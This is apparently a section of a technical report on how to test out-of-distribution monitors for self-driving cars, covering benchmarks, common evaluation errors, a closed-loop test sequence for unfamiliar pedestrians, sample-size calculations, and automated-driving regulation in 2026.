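Wear and dirt on a camera can also affect a detector's performance. Huber's *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024) reported tests with ageing image sensors, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur. All the detectors tested had weaknesses, and changing even a single pixel, as can happen when a sensor ages, sometimes altered their performance noticeably. A threshold chosen with a new camera may therefore be wrong a few years later, so the test data should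 include recordings from worn cameras.

Other benchmarks can help testers distinguish unfamiliar inputs from planner failures. *The Constant Eye* (2026) introduces navdream, a set of 69,120 images made by restyling real NAVSIM recordings. A generative model changes each scene's appearance, for example to heavy snow, dusk or a toy-like simulator, while largely preserving the road's shape and the objects' positions, so the safe path should stay much the same. Testers could run a planner on both versions, note where its plan gets worse, and check whether the monitor raises alarms in those cases or whenever the style changes.

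*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, includes a "full-spectrum" test that covers changes in appearance and meaning together, much like the day and night scenes with a person lying in the lane.

### Common errors in testing

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Frames from one scene are in both the training and test data | Accuracy falls when testers keep each location entirely in one set |
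| Testers tune the threshold on the test data | False alarms rise or recall falls on new drives |
| The anomalies are too easy | Average brightness detects them almost as well |
| One pooled AUROC covers every kind of anomaly | Recall for pedestrians is far below recall for weather |
| The test has no simple baseline | A rule based on speed, or random alarms at the same rate, does as well |
| All results are open-loop | Alarms look accurate, but collisions do not fall when the car acts on them |

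Dario and colleagues avoided the first error by assigning each runway entirely to either training or validation. The equivalent for a car is to keep every recording of a junction in one set, even if the recordings come from different days.

Pooling can hide a complete failure on pedestrians. Suppose a test has 950 foggy scenes and 50 with an unfamiliar pedestrian, and compares them all with the same normal scenes. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 on fog and 0.5 on pedestrians has a pooled AUROC of:

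0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.966

A monitor's developers could report an excellent overall result even if its scores for pedestrians are no better than guesses. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) has a better test design for object detectors. It takes detectors trained on clear daytime scenes, tests them in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and compares how much performance drops for cars, buses, trucks and people. Monitor tests need at least that much detail, with separate results for each kind of pedestrian and each light condition.

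The runway study shows why the baselines should include random alarms. Without them, a catch rate of 100% in noise looks like a success. In closed-loop tests, another useful baseline is a car that always drives more slowly. If it avoids as many collisions as the monitored car and makes similar progress, the monitor adds nothing.

### A test sequence for unfamiliar pedestrians

Testers should count encounters rather than frames. An encounter starts when a human reviewer can first find the person in the recording and ends at the last braking point, where an alarm would still let the car stop in time. The distance from this point to the person, b, is the car's stopping distance, which is 30 metres in the example of a person lying in the lane. If the alarm comes when the person is x metres away and the car's speed is v, the warning time is (x − b)/v. At 50 km/h, an alarm at 44 metres gives a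 warning time of one second. An alarm at 25 metres gives a negative warning time and counts as a miss, even though it might reduce the force of the impact.

A test could proceed in this order:

1. The developers freeze the driving model, the monitor, the threshold and the car's response, and write down the results that would count as a pass. Independent testers hold the test encounters. Hodge and colleagues describe the same separation for safety-critical models, with verification data that the developers cannot use in training.
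2. The testers run the driving model alone through each encounter in a closed-loop simulator. They record whether it hits the person or passes too close.
3. They run the monitor on the same encounters without letting it control the car. They report event-level recall, the share of encounters with an alarm before the last braking point, separately for encounters that the model failed and those it handled. They also report the warning time that 95% of the timely alarms exceeded, because an average would hide the late ones.
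4. They play complete ordinary drives through the monitor and count false alarms per hour, including drives at night and in rain.
5. They repeat the closed-loop encounters with the monitor in control of the response, keeping everything else the same. They count the collisions it prevents and the new ones it causes. They also run ordinary traffic in which the following cars can react to sudden braking.
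6. They repeat some encounters on a closed track, with a mannequin and the car's own computer, then let the monitor run silently on public roads and review its alarms.

The sequence works for both direct-control models and planners, because the simulator converts either kind of output into movement. In step 3, if a direct-control model brakes before the alarm, the last braking point moves closer to the person, so testers should recalculate it from the car's actual speed.

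The results of steps 4 and 5 should be considered together. Suppose a car encounters someone lying in the lane once in 10,000 hours, the driving model fails in a quarter of these encounters, and the monitor prevents 80% of the resulting collisions. The monitor then prevents one collision in 50,000 hours. If it also brakes needlessly once in 100 hours, it does so 500 times for each collision it prevents. If one in 500 needless stops led to a rear-end collision, the monitor would cause as many collisions as it prevents, though probably less severe ones. A monitor that also covers many other rare situations would brake needlessly fewer times for each collision it prevents.

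### How many encounters are enough

Suppose the developers want to show that recall is at least 95%. If the true recall were exactly 95%, the chance that the monitor detects all of n independent encounters, one per location, would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% when n is 59, so about sixty locations without a miss are enough for 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one, the developers need a larger test.

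| Misses allowed | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 encounters | 59 | 90 |
| 1 | 77 | 93 | 130 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 | 165 |

A good monitor can easily fail the smallest test, which requires it to detect all 59 encounters. A monitor with a true recall of 99% would pass only 55% of the time. A test with 208 encounters that allows up to five misses gives the same 95% confidence, and that monitor would pass it about 98% of the time. The testers must choose the number of encounters before they start, because the stated confidence is too high if they keep adding encounters until the monitor passes.

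These numbers apply to one kind of encounter. A developer who wants the same assurance for people lying down, wheelchair users and people carrying large objects needs at least 59 encounters with each group. If the claim is about encounters that the driving model fails, and the model fails a quarter of all encounters, testers need about 236 encounters to find 59 failures.

At one encounter per 10,000 hours of ordinary driving, collecting 59 encounters would take about 590,000 hours, so most of them must come from a simulator. The calculation doesn't account for the chance that the simulator differs from the road. The track tests help check for such differences, but even if all ten runs on a track succeed, we can be 95% confident only that recall there is above about 74%.

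### Standards and regulation in late 2026

Two international documents are directly relevant to such a test, but neither sets a minimum recall or a maximum false-alarm rate for an OOD monitor. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as when a working camera and correctly running software fail to recognise a person. It calls for developers to look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, test for unknown ones, and keep watching for them after the car goes on sale. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI components, including their training data and monitoring in operation.

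The main change in 2026 was a United Nations global technical regulation on automated driving. Countries including China, Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom, along with the EU, voted for it on June 24, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations. Governments still have to put it into their own law. A parallel measure, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on July 30. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December.

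According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the global regulation requires a safety management system, monitoring after deployment, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Japan's representative explained that both sets of rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The law firm Sidley similarly noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft does not prescribe a single performance metric.

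The regulation also requires "in-service performance monitoring and reporting" and a system that stores driving data, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). This means the manufacturer tracks how its cars perform on the road, which is different from installing an onboard monitor that checks the driving model several times a second. Such a monitor could supply some of the evidence, alongside crash reports, hard-braking events and a random sample of unflagged recordings.

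China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on July 30. It covers cars that drive themselves under some conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person who should take over does not respond, the car must be able to change lanes and try to stop safely at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Developers who use a monitor's alarm to request a takeover would have to test this whole sequence, not just the alarm.

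In the United States, NHTSA sought public comments on the draft global regulation in early 2026, partly to inform possible rules of its own. According to NHTSA documents, it also asked for approval to renew its requirement that companies report incidents involving automated and driver-assistance systems, with changes meant to make reporting easier. Incident reports can reveal a collision that a monitor failed to prevent, but not the monitor's false-alarm rate or how often it gave a timely warning.
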